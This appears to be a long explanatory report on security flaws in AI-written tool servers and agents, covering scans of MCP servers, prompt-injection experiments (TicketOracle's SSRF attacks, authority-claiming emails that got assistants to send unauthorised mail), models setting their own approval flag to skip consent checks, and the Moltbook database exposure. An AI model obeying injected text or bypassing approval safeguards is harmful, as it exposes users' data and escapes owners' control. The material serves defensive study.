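| Stage | Who or what made the selection | Candidate flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| First search | An agent running Google's Gemini | 17,558 |
| Removal of obvious errors | The same model with a different prompt | Over 15,000 |
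| Sampling | Random choice | 2,287 |
| Verification | An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 | 438 |
| Manual review | The researchers | 93 |

The Gemini agent tended to flag every potential problem, despite instructions not to. Asking it to criticise its own results removed fewer than 15% of them. The Claude agent was much stricter, but the researchers still rejected nearly four in five candidates it kept.

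In 56% of the 438 cases, the agent had ignored the context. For example, it sometimes reported that SQL injection would let an attacker write to a database when the server already allowed writing. Another 17% were reports of missing authentication, which the researchers had told the agent to ignore because most tool servers have none. About 5% were real flaws that an attacker would be very unlikely to exploit.

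Oliveira and Fiser confirmed 21% of the candidates they reviewed, compared with 83% for Zha and colleagues. The lower rate may reflect less accurate agents, but the standards also differed. Zha and colleagues confirmed a report if they could reproduce its effect in an isolated environment. Oliveira and Fiser also rejected cases where the access needed for the attack would already let the attacker do the same damage another way.

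SQL injection was the most common of the 93 confirmed flaws, at 26%. Remote code execution came next at 22.5%, often through command injection in a tool that wraps a command-line program, as in Snyk's example. Path traversal accounted for 19%, and another 7.5% bypassed an existing login. SQL injection did not appear in the tests by Ananto and colleagues, probably because an agent can read a server's code without having its database.

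SQL injection accounted for 26% of confirmed flaws, which is consistent with models passing most of Veracode's SQL tasks because the figure is a share of flaws, not a failure rate. Many tool servers exist to query databases, so their code contains many queries that could be flawed, and people presumably wrote some of that code.

Oliveira and Fiser go on to estimate how many flaws a full review would find, and arrive at about 770. The calculation is simple:

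- 93 confirmed flaws ÷ 2,287 sampled candidates = 4.07%
- 4.07% × 19,000 repositories = about 770

The estimate mixes two units because it multiplies 4.07%, a rate per candidate flaw, by a number of repositories. The paper also describes the range around the estimate, 600 to 1,650, both as a number of vulnerabilities and as a number of repositories that contain them.

If the Gemini agent had flagged twice as many candidates and all the extra ones had been false alarms, a random sample of 2,287 would have contained about half as many real flaws. The estimate would have fallen to about 385, even though the code in the repositories was the same.

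The rate should apply to the roughly 15,000 candidates that the sample came from, which gives about 610 flaws. This is fairly close to 770 only because there happened to be almost as many candidates as repositories. The 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories, so at the same ratio 610 flaws would be in about 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the total. The number of repositories is probably somewhat lower, because a full review would find more flaws in repositories that already had one.

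The true number could still be well above either estimate, including 770. The Claude agent discarded 1,849 of the sampled candidates, and nobody checked how many of those were real flaws. The Gemini agent may also have missed some flaws entirely.

### Whether AI-written servers have more flaws

Oliveira and Fiser first looked for repositories with AI-generated code by checking GitHub's records of who had worked on each project. AI bots such as GitHub Copilot had been active in 8.3% of the repositories. But these records don't show when a developer used an assistant and saved the work under their own name, so the researchers also searched the code for traits they associate with AI.

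These traits include emoji, decorative boxes made of text characters, excessive comments, and large amounts of defensive code, such as try-catch blocks, which let a program carry on after an error. Oliveira and Fiser chose the traits from their own observations, their experience with language models and wider discussion. They don't report testing them on code whose author was known. At least one trait, heavy defensive code, can clearly have another cause. One file contained 14,764 defensive blocks, which they attribute to converting an existing web interface into a tool server.

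The share of repositories that look AI-written depends heavily on which trait one uses and where one sets the threshold:

| Sign of AI | Share of all repositories | Expected number in a random 68 |
|---|---|---|
| More than ten try-catch blocks in one file | 8.3% | 6 |
| The same, with the threshold lowered to five | 19% | 13 |
| Emoji in source code | 19.3% | 13 |
| Decorative boxes | 23.6% | 16 |
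| More than one emoji in any file, including documentation | 36% | 25 |
| Unused imports (code the program loads but never uses) | 50.3% | 34 |

Oliveira and Fiser concluded from several of these signs, taken together, that at least 20% of the repositories contained AI-generated code. Their judgement is reasonable, but they didn't reach it by applying one rule to every repository.

They then report that 29 of the 68 repositories with confirmed flaws (42.6%) showed signs of AI. The sample is small, so the usual 95% interval is wide, at 0.426 ± 1.96 × √(0.426 × 0.574 ÷ 68), or roughly 31% to 54%. Even the lower end is well above 20%, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap if both figures came from the same rule.

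However, Oliveira and Fiser don't state which traits or thresholds produced the 42.6%, and the table shows how much the comparison depends on them. If they counted only files with more than ten try-catch blocks, 29 is about five times the expected number. If they counted more than one emoji anywhere, 29 is only slightly more than the expected 25, and the difference could easily be luck. If unused imports were enough, the repositories with flaws would look slightly less AI-written than average. The 20% for all repositories is also a deliberately cautious minimum, so comparing it with a plain count for the flawed ones makes the gap look bigger than it is.

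Repository size could produce the same gap even if the rules were identical. A large repository has more places for a flaw, an emoji or a crowded file. The sampling makes this worse because the researchers drew candidate flaws at random, not repositories, so a repository with 20 candidates had far more chances to be included than a repository with one.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 800 small repositories with five files each and 200 large ones with 50 files each. Every file has a 2% chance of showing a sign of AI authorship and, independently, a 1% chance of containing a flaw.

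| | Small repositories | Large repositories | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| With a sign of AI | 77 | 127 | 204 (20%) |
| With a flaw | 39 | 79 | 118 |
| With both | 4 | 50 | 54 (46% of those with a flaw) |

The result is 20% overall and 46% among the flawed repositories, which is close to what Oliveira and Fiser found. But AI has no effect on security in this example. The difference is entirely due to most of the flawed repositories being large.

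The real repositories seem to vary a lot in size. Oliveira and Fiser analysed 566,845 files, an average of about 30 per repository, while the median in Hasan and colleagues' sample was nine. The samples differ, but an average so far above the median suggests a few very large projects among many small ones. Hasan and colleagues also found more code smells (signs of poorly structured code) in the group of servers with the most code.

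What a server does may also matter. A server that runs commands or queries a database has more ways to be vulnerable than one that converts miles to kilometres. It also needs more error handling, so it will tend to have more try-catch blocks whoever wrote it.

GitHub's records of bot activity show the opposite pattern from the traits in the code. Bots had been active in two of the 68 repositories with confirmed flaws, or 3%, compared with 8.3% of all repositories. In one of those two, bots accounted for five of 13,936 recorded events. This is weak evidence that AI makes servers safer, because a random 68 repositories would include two or fewer with bot activity about 7% of the time. The records, like the signatures on commits, also miss most use of coding assistants. Still, if AI authorship strongly predicted flaws, both the code traits and the bot records would probably show at least a hint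 of it.

The study supports, at most, an association between a certain style of code and confirmed flaws. It doesn't show that AI caused the flaws. The servers may differ in who wrote them, as well as in size and purpose. Inexperienced developers may rely more on assistants, and might have written servers that were just as vulnerable, or worse, by hand. A better comparison would apply one stated rule to every repository and match flawed servers with unflawed ones of similar size and purpose. Oliveira and Fiser may already have most of the data for that. Testing whether AI causes flaws would require an experiment in which assistants and people write the same servers.

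If the association holds up, it could help someone decide which of 19,000 repositories to review first. It would be much less useful to a developer checking whether a particular server is safe, because 39 of the 68 repositories with confirmed flaws showed no signs of AI.

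## How generated agents handle untrusted text

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether coding assistants write agents that are vulnerable to prompt injection. Such a test could involve having several assistants build an agent, putting hostile text in each agent's inbox or search results, and recording what the agent does. Researchers have tested assistant-written code, mostly in ordinary software, and have attacked existing agents. For example, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use. The organisers set up those scenarios, so the results measure how well models resist hostile text, not how well assistants build agents.

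What researchers have measured is flaws in existing agent software. That assistants reproduce those flaws is an inference.

### Unsafe ways to pass text around

The simplest mistake is to join the owner's instructions and a stranger's text into one prompt. *Injection Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, guidance from Europe's research network GÉANT, asserts that AI-generated code often does this. It gives an example, a line of code that appends the user's input to the instructions, but no figures. A safer program sends the instructions and the outside text as separate messages and labels the outside text as data. This helps because developers train models to treat the two differently, but the training doesn't guarantee that a model will.

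Tool results cause the same problem later in the loop. If the shop's tool server returns a whole order record as one block of text, the model gets no sign that a customer wrote the delivery note. A better server returns only the fields the agent needs and marks the note as the customer's words. Outside text is common in tool results. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) sampled 20 of 86 popular servers, and all 20 read from at least one external source.

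A program can also pass the model's output straight to a database, browser or shell, which turns prompt injection into code injection. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, part of a widely used list of security risks, compares this practice to giving users indirect access to extra functions. Unlike the other two mistakes, this one can usually be fixed completely, because the standard remedies for code injection still work.

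People often report this last kind of flaw as prompt injection, which can lead a developer to reword the prompt and leave the vulnerable query in place. According to MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry on unchecked model output in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, many such reports seem to describe ordinary injection where the input comes from a model.

### The official category for unsafe prompts

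MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains that catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, while a CVE identifies one vulnerability in one product. In November 2024 MITRE added *CWE-1427*, which covers products that build prompts from external data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's directions. It is a subtype of command injection.

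One of the entry's examples is a chatbot that explains the difference between two CWE numbers. The program's prompt includes whatever the user types, so a user can add instructions. The fix is to accept only text in the form of a CWE number, which works because valid input has a narrow format. The shop could check an order number the same way, but not a customer's email, which can contain any text. MITRE rates input sanitisation as highly effective, which seems optimistic for free text, especially as MITRE also writes in the entry that a model often has no way to distinguish malicious language.

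The category may also not fit the shop's agent well. According to a note in the entry, a different category may be needed when a program builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, as in indirect prompt injection. An order record with a hostile delivery note could fall under that exception.

GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 19 published vulnerabilities in that category by mid-October 2026. They include flaws in GitLab, a platform for hosting code, and in tools that Amazon publishes for building agents. The true number is probably much higher, since the category is new and many similar flaws carry an older label such as command injection.

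In two of the records, the same design mistake let the model skip a safeguard by setting an option in its own tool call. Amazon's tools were supposed to ask a person for consent before running code, and MoviePilot, an open-source media program, was supposed to refuse commands on a list of dangerous ones. To prevent the model from supplying its own approval, the program has to get approval through a channel the model can't write to. A coding assistant could easily make this mistake, because a parameter that means "the user has confirmed" looks like a sensible safety feature.

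### One application, seven models

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examined how classic web flaws reappear when a language model sits between the user and the rest of an application. They conclude that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the flaw itself.

TicketOracle is a chatbot built to test one such flaw, server-side request forgery. It answers questions about concerts, and its only tool fetches whatever web address the model supplies. The chatbot runs on the same machine as an administration service, which it can reach but outsiders can't.

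In four direct attacks, a chat user tried to make the model contact the internal service to find out what was running, read user records, delete data, or trigger an action that returned no visible response. In a fifth scenario, the attacker planted text in a concert review, and an innocent user later asked about that concert. The researchers ran each scenario ten times per model in April 2026.

They also tried a hardened prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. It stopped every direct attack on every model. The planted text was harder to stop:

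| Model | Successful direct attacks, plain prompt (of 40) | Successful planted text, plain prompt (of 10) | Successful planted text, hardened prompt (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row used the same application code, but the success rate of direct attacks ranged from 0% to 100%. A developer who built TicketOracle with Claude Opus 4.6 and tried these attacks would have seen no problem. If they later switched to a cheaper model, the same code could start giving out user records.

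Oddly, the hardened prompt seems to have made Llama's result worse. One possible reason is that the planted text claimed the list of permitted addresses had changed, which is more plausible when the prompt contains such a list. But the difference is only four trials, and the ten trials took place in one conversation, so an early success or refusal could influence the later ones. The zeros also need caution, because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not refine their attacks against the models that resisted.

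The recommended fix doesn't depend on the model. The tool should accept an event's identifier instead of an address, and ordinary code should build the address from that identifier. The network should also block the chatbot from reaching internal services. With both measures, an attacker who completely fools the model can do little more than make it look up the wrong event.

The study also describes a published case much like the shop's. A customer service chatbot looked up order numbers without checking who was asking, and it gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. Its code allowed this, so users didn't need clever wording to get the information.

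### Data flowing both ways

*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) looks for related flaws in real tool servers. It follows data in two directions: from the model's arguments to operations such as running a command, and from outside sources back to the model. In one known vulnerability, a server for managing cloud software returned program logs to the model, and text in those logs could influence a later tool call.

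MCP-BiFlow, a program by Hou and colleagues, reads a server's code without running it. It identifies the functions an agent can call, then traces where data from outside ends up. Ordinary scanners struggle with this because tool servers declare their functions in many different ways. MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, while the best of four other scanners found 11. The researchers assembled the test set themselves, which may favour their tool somewhat, but the gap is large.

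They then ran it on 15,452 repositories, and it found 549 groups of possible flaws in 424 servers. After manual review, they confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, or about 0.6% of the repositories. Of these paths, 111 led to code execution, five to a database query and two to server-side request forgery.

The 0.6% figure is far below those from scanners that flag any weakness, because the researchers counted only complete paths from outside data to a dangerous operation. They also excluded missing permission checks unless these resulted in an unsafe flow of data, so a server that lets anybody read any order would not be counted.

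One confirmed server retrieves security reports from a public website. It converted part of the website's response into a data structure by running it as code, so anyone who could control that response could run code on the user's machine. The safe version uses a parser that reads the response purely as data. A programmer checking only the tool's arguments would miss this flaw because the dangerous text comes from the website.

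All 118 paths end in an operation such as running code, so the study doesn't measure how often servers return outside text to the model unmarked. Returning unmarked text is harder to count as a flaw, because search tools are meant to return outside text.

### From existing software to generated agents

None of these studies recorded whether a coding assistant wrote the code. The argument that assistants reproduce the same patterns is based on their record with ordinary software. *SecureForge* (2026) found that models produced detectable weaknesses 23% of the time even when the prompt asked for secure code and named the weaknesses to be tested. The researchers had chosen prompts that tend to lead to flaws, so the rate for typical requests may be lower. Still, the result suggests that naming a weakness in the prompt isn't enough to keep it out of the generated code.

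The unsafe patterns are also the shortest code that works, and tests with harmless emails won't reveal them. Developers can't rely on their platform to protect against them either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found documented defences against prompt injection for only seven of 30 deployed agents, and found that agent-building platforms generally left safeguards as optional modules. Some of the other 23 agents may have undocumented defences.

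However, models now use parameterised queries in most SQL tasks, and they may have learned some of the newer precautions too. Assistants probably write agents with these weaknesses often, but nobody knows the rate or whether it is higher than for human programmers.

### Designs that assume the model can be fooled

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider general-purpose agents unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. They propose building narrower agents, designed so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it.

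They describe six designs:

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content that a planned call sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
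| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees outside text, while another reads that text but has no tools | Corrupt a value that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the outside data | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Affect the query, but not the wording of the reply |

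Suppose a user tells an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. Under the plan-then-execute pattern, the model first commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

That design assumes the request comes from someone the agent should obey. At the shop, the request is the stranger's email, so a plan based on it would be no safer than the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead suggest the action selector or context minimisation for customer service chatbots. An action selector for the shop might look like this:

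```python
kind, order_id = classify(email.body)  # a model with no tools
order = find_order(order_id, customer=email.sender)

if kind == "order_status" and order:
    send(email.sender, status_template(order))
else:
    forward_to_owner(email)
```

The model reads the email and returns a label and an order number. Ordinary code does everything else. `find_order` uses a parameterised query and returns an order only if it belongs to the sender. The mail system must already have verified the sender's address. At worst, a hostile email causes the model to return a wrong label or order number, so the sender receives the status of one of their own orders or the owner receives an email to handle.

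This makes the agent much less useful. A customer who asks where a parcel is and whether it can go to a neighbour might get a standard message that answers only one of those questions. Every new kind of request needs new code, and until somebody writes it, the owner has to answer those emails. Many people want an agent because it can handle requests that nobody planned for.

The owner could recover some of this by letting a model without tools draft the reply from the email and that customer's order. Hostile text could then affect the wording, but the program would still send the reply only to the customer, and the model would have nobody else's data to reveal. The remaining risk is that the reply commits the owner to something, such as a refund. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. Removing the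 customer's message before the model writes the reply would prevent this but make the reply less relevant to what the customer wrote.

### Whether prompt injection is permanent

These designs limit what untrusted text can do, but sometimes an agent should act on what a stranger tells it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command. The agent should act only if the approval is real, but an agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore the true ones.

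Their formal argument compares two situations. In one, the approval is real and the refund is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has invented it. If everything the agent can observe is identical in both, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. Then:

- the chance of paying the attacker is *p*
- the chance of refusing the genuine request is 1 − *p*

An agent that can't tell genuine payment requests from false ones pays both at the same rate, *p*. If it pays 30% of them, it will pay 30% of the false ones and refuse 70% of the genuine ones. These two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Better training can change *p*, but it can't reduce both errors at once.

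The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists, that an attacker can create the false one, and that somebody has settled which action is appropriate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the first assumption may not hold in every deployment. If the agent can check the approval in a reliable record, the two situations no longer look the same and the result doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that some unverifiable claims will always remain, because attackers can invent new contexts and each method of checking covers only some contexts.

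Experiments suggest that current models are vulnerable to emails implying that the user has already authorised a reply. A model wrote such emails and revised the ones that failed for up to 15 rounds. After revision, the emails led an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% before revision. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

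The test conditions favoured the attacker because the assistant was instructed to act autonomously without asking the user first, and any email it sent, even a harmless confirmation, counted as a successful attack. The result shows how easily a persistent attacker can get a model to act on untrusted text, but not how often attacks on real products cause damage.

The experiments also show why filters can't solve this problem alone. Two prompt injection detectors were tested on distinguishing emails that falsely claimed authority from nearly identical emails that didn't. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their only input was the email, which didn't include what the user had authorised.

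The theorem applies to people as well as language models. A human clerk who receives an identical email and can't check it faces the same choice between paying fraudsters and refusing honest people. Companies have long dealt with this by keeping records, requiring a second signature for large payments, and limiting what one employee can do. "Always" in the paper's title means that an agent acting alone on unverifiable claims will make some mistakes, not that an attacker can make any agent do anything.

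The shop's agent can check a claim to own an order against the database. If someone claims that the shop's owner promised a refund over the phone, there may be no record of it, so the agent should pass the claim to the owner.

### Authority before wording

Careful wording in the prompt helps. TicketOracle's hardened prompt stopped every direct attack. In 100 scenarios from another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, agents received an authorised internal request together with an unauthorised request to email an outsider. When the instructions stated that outside emails needed approval, the share of unauthorised emails fell from 34% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 65% to 12% for GPT-5.2. The effect of prompt wording varies with the model and the attack, but a database account that can't read other customers' orders gives the same protection whichever model the shop uses.

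A coding assistant asked to protect an agent against prompt injection may only add a sentence to the agent's prompt. Even one of MITRE's examples of good code does this. The original agent has a secret token in its instructions, and the improved version adds an instruction never to reveal it. The entry then suggests a stronger remedy, designing the agent so that the secret doesn't have to be in its instructions. An assistant that had learned from the example alone would add the instruction and leave the token in place.

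It is therefore more useful to ask what a generated agent could do if its model were completely fooled. The shop's owner or a reviewer can answer that from the tools, the credentials and the code around them, without inventing any attacks. They can check whether the agent can read every order, email any address or run commands, and remove any access the job doesn't need.

Researchers could run the missing experiment in a similar way, by asking assistants to build agents, replacing each agent's model with a script that attempts harmful tool calls, and recording which calls the code allows. That would measure the security of the assistants' code separately from the model's resistance to malicious instructions.

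## Permission checks, identity and credentials

If an email fools the shop agent's model, the damage depends on what the surrounding code lets the agent do. For each tool call, that code has to determine who is calling, what that caller may do, whether a person must approve the action, and which credential the tool uses. Code that merges these decisions, for example by treating a valid login as permission for everything, is easy to write and works just as well in a demonstration.

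### Four questions in one refund

Suppose the shop's owner asks a coding assistant to add a tool for refunds. A careful version keeps the four questions apart:

```python
def refund(order_id, amount, session):
    customer = verified_customer(session)            # who is calling
    order = find_order(order_id, customer=customer)  # what they may do
    if order is None or not 0 < amount <= order.refundable:
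        return "Not allowed"
    if amount > 50 and not owner_approved(order_id, amount):
        return ask_owner(order_id, amount)           # must a person approve?
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount, key=REFUND_ONLY_KEY)  # credential
```

The model supplies the order number and the amount, but the program supplies the session, which records whose verified email address the request came from. If the tool took a customer number as an argument instead, the model would fill it in from the email, so a sender could impersonate another customer by including that customer's number.

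An integration has to check what a caller is allowed to do, as well as who they are. For example, a logged-in customer is entitled to refunds only on their own orders, and only up to the amount they paid.

Human approval doesn't replace a permission check. An owner who sees "Refund $60 on order 1042?" can judge whether $60 is reasonable, but may not notice that the person asking for the refund didn't place the order. The Model Context Protocol (2026) standard also only recommends that a person be able to deny tool calls, so a server and its client can comply without asking anyone for approval.

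*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden instructions on GitHub, recommends never letting a model's verdict open a security gate alone, because the verdict is text an attacker can influence. It also recommends narrow credentials. An agent that sorts bug reports needs only to read reports and add labels, so it shouldn't hold a token that can change the project's code. The refund tool follows the same principle with a key that can only issue refunds.

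### How a weak caller borrows a strong credential

The tool server uses its own password for every request to the shop's order database, so the database can't check which customer a request is for. If the server doesn't check either, any customer who emails can get access to whatever orders that password can reach. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

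One remedy is to keep the powerful credential and check every request in the server. This works, but a missing or faulty check in any one tool can undermine the protection. A server with twelve tools needs twelve correct checks, and an assistant that later adds a thirteenth tool has to include a check for it too.

The other remedy is to limit the access that the server can give its callers. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* distinguishes credentials stored on the server from those that the client, the agent's program, sends with each request. Server-held credentials usually lack separate roles for different callers, so they can easily give a caller more access than it should have. Trend Micro considers passing credentials from the client the safest method in theory, if developers implement it correctly.

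Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from taking the shortcut of forwarding its caller's token to the next service. For example, an order server that calls a payment service has to obtain a separate token for the payment service. If the same token worked at both, anyone who stole it from one could use it at the other.

The same document describes a subtler form of the problem, which arises when a tool server connects many agent programs to an outside service, such as a calendar, and uses one identity for all of them. A user who has approved the server for one program could unknowingly approve it for an attacker's program too. The server must therefore ask for the user's consent for each newly registered program before it forwards the request.

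None of this quite fits the shop, because its customers don't have their own database accounts or tokens. But the database can still apply a rule to each row, so that even a carelessly written tool gets only the current customer's rows. A missing rule of this kind caused one of the best-documented failures of a vibe-coded platform.

### Moltbook's missing rule

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, went viral in early 2026. Its founder wrote publicly, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook", and credited AI with turning his idea for the architecture into a working site. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes what the company's researchers found within minutes of browsing the site like ordinary users.

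Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service that is popular for vibe-coded applications because it is easy to set up. The code that the site sent to every visitor's browser contained a Supabase key. Supabase designs this kind of key, which identifies the project, to be public. Row-level security, a set of database rules that decide which rows each caller may read or change, is supposed to protect the data.

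Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key worked like an administrator's password. For a table of agents, the missing rule could look like this:

```sql
alter table agents enable row level security;

create policy "Owners can read their own agents"
  on agents for select
  using (owner_id = auth.uid());
```

The first line blocks anyone using the public key from accessing the table. The policy then lets logged-in users read only the rows they own. The database applies this rule to every request, even if the code sending the request doesn't check permissions.

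Anyone could read roughly 1.5 million agent tokens in Moltbook's database, each enough to take over an agent's account. The database also exposed 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Most of the addresses seem to have come from a list of 29,631 sign-ups for a planned developer product. Some of the private messages contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys, so accounts on those services were also at risk.

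Anyone could also change the data, which Wiz proved by editing a live post. This was more serious than it would be on an ordinary social network because Moltbook's readers were agents, and an attacker could have put hostile instructions into posts that thousands of them read.

The repair took four rounds. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the team secured the first tables by 23:29 and several more, including the private messages, at 00:13. Wiz then found that it could still edit posts. The team may not have thought to protect the posts table because posts are meant to be public, but a publicly readable table still needs a rule about who can write to it. The team fixed this at 00:44. Wiz then found more exposed tables, and the team made the last fix at 01:00, just under three hours after the report.

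Moltbook also had no way to tell an agent from a person using a script. Its 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each.

Wiz, which sells security products, traces the exposure to one configuration setting and argues that AI tools don't yet reason about access controls on a developer's behalf. The case is good evidence that a vibe-coded platform can reach a large audience without a basic permission rule, but Wiz's account doesn't establish why the rule was missing. The assistant may never have mentioned row-level security, or the developer may have ignored a suggestion to use it.

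### What the MCP standard requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the standard for tool servers, makes authorization optional, so the standard does not rule out a server that anyone can use. Servers that communicate over the web should follow the standard's rules if they support authorization, while servers that run on the user's own machine should take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

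The rules build on OAuth 2.1, a general standard in which a separate login service issues tokens. The agent's program must send its token with every request, but never in the web address, where it could end up in logs. The server must check that the login service issued the token for that server, and reject any other token.

Tokens also carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read". The agent's program should request only the scopes it needs. If it tries something its token doesn't cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the program can then ask the user to grant it.

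Programs must also check which login service a response came from, so that a malicious service can't trick them into handing over a token or code that an honest service issued. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the July changes as refinements that clarify the trust relationships between these parties.

Even full compliance leaves the shop's main problem unsolved. An assistant that implements OAuth has mostly established who is calling, but only part of what the caller may do. A scope called "orders:read" allows the agent to read orders without specifying whose, so the server could validate every token correctly and still give one customer another customer's address.

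### How many servers are open to anyone

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, tested tool servers that were live on the internet. Padilla collected possible addresses from 11 public sources, such as software registries and website certificate records, and sent each one the protocol's opening message. Padilla confirmed 640 servers in four rounds between 15 and 24 July 2026, then used a testing program to examine 414 of them.

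Padilla's main result is that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Many of these servers used a fixed token or an API key instead, although Padilla's discussion sometimes calls them unauthenticated. Only one of the four rounds included a count of servers that let anyone use their tools without a credential, which was 106 of 464 (23%). Some of the fixed tokens were predictable or empty, so the share that was open in practice was probably a little higher.

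The 91.8% also comes from a sample that left out many well-protected servers. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it answered the opening message, and excluded those that refused with an authentication error. For ethical reasons, the tests covered only servers reachable without logging in. If the sample had included, for example, another 400 servers that required a login and all used OAuth, the share without OAuth would have been 380 of 814, or 47%. Nobody knows how many servers were excluded, so the study can't show what share of all public tool servers lack OAuth. An earlier scan of 7,973 servers, which Padilla cites, also found that most lacked it.

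Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without requiring a credential. If such a tool works as described, a stranger can run commands on the machine behind it. Padilla identified these tools mostly from their names, descriptions and inputs, and ran only harmless test commands, so some may run in isolated environments where a stranger can do little damage. One server can also offer many such tools, so the 687 tools could belong to far fewer servers.

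Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 (42%) were gone three days later. Padilla reads this as a sign that people put servers online as quick experiments. However, only nine of the 41 servers with the most severe problems (22%) had disappeared, so these tended to stay up longer.

Padilla blames the defaults more than the developers. MCP began mainly as a way to run servers on one's own machine, where the operating system decides who can start a program. Developers lose that protection when they move the same server to a public address, and the usual setup command produces a web server without authentication. A coding assistant that follows the standard examples would probably produce the same kind of server. Padilla didn't record who or what wrote the servers, though, so the study can't show how often assistants do this.

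### Servers that lend out their file access

A server on the user's machine isn't open to strangers, but it has the user's file permissions, which are another kind of powerful credential. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when outside text influences which file a tool opens.

Approval prompts don't limit which files the server can access. The user approves a call with certain arguments, and the server carries it out with all of the user's file permissions. If a tool claims to work inside one project folder but nothing enforces that, the user has approved access to more files than the prompt suggests.

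Huang and colleagues listed 21,097 servers from nine registries and sorted 4,806 of them by what they did. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could handle files although their main purpose was something else. The researchers treat this figure only as a rough signal of where to look. It isn't a vulnerability rate, because some of these servers need to handle files to do their job. For example, a server that remembers notes between conversations has to save them somewhere.

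Their stronger evidence comes from a test with three parts. They planted a fake credential outside the area that a tool should need, then made three kinds of call:

1. A hostile call with no restrictions on the server had to return the fake credential.
2. A normal call had to work while the operating system confined the server to its proper folders.
3. The hostile call had to fail under that same confinement.

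A case counted only if it passed all three parts. The researchers confirmed 150 cases. In 136, the server's response contained the exact text of the planted credential, and the other 14 relied on different signs, such as a changed file. The number can't be turned into a share of servers, because one server can account for several cases and the researchers chose likely candidates to test. The 150 cases also don't show that confinement always works, because any case it failed to stop would not have counted.

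Only 38 of the 150 cases involved bypassing an existing check. In the rest, the server apparently had no explicit check, and the usual fix for path traversal would apply.

Two of the flaws were in Anthropic's own tool server for Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code. One of the server's tools adds files to the next saved version of a project. This tool didn't check that the files were inside the project, so a second tool, which displays pending changes, could reveal the contents of a private file. The repaired version adds files through Git's command-line program, which rejects files outside the project.

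The other flaw was in a tool that could start a new project in any folder, including one that held private keys. The keys would then be inside a project, so a check that files belong to the project would have allowed access to them. Anthropic removed the tool. A check should instead test whether files are in the folder the user chose to work in, and no tool call should be able to change that folder.

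### Risky patterns in agents' pull requests

The servers in these studies had unknown authors, but *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined code known to have been submitted by agents, including Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor, Devin and Codex. The study covered 16,112 changes to sensitive files, such as scripts, deployment settings and files that hold secrets, in 4,022 pull requests from an existing collection. It used two language models to search for "security smells", patterns that suggest a risk without proving one.

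They flagged 38.9% of the pull requests. Since the study selected pull requests that touch sensitive files, the rate for all agent-written changes is probably lower. The poster for the study lists 8,701 smells:

| Pattern | Typical example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned software | A build step that fetches whatever currently has a certain label | 7,160 |
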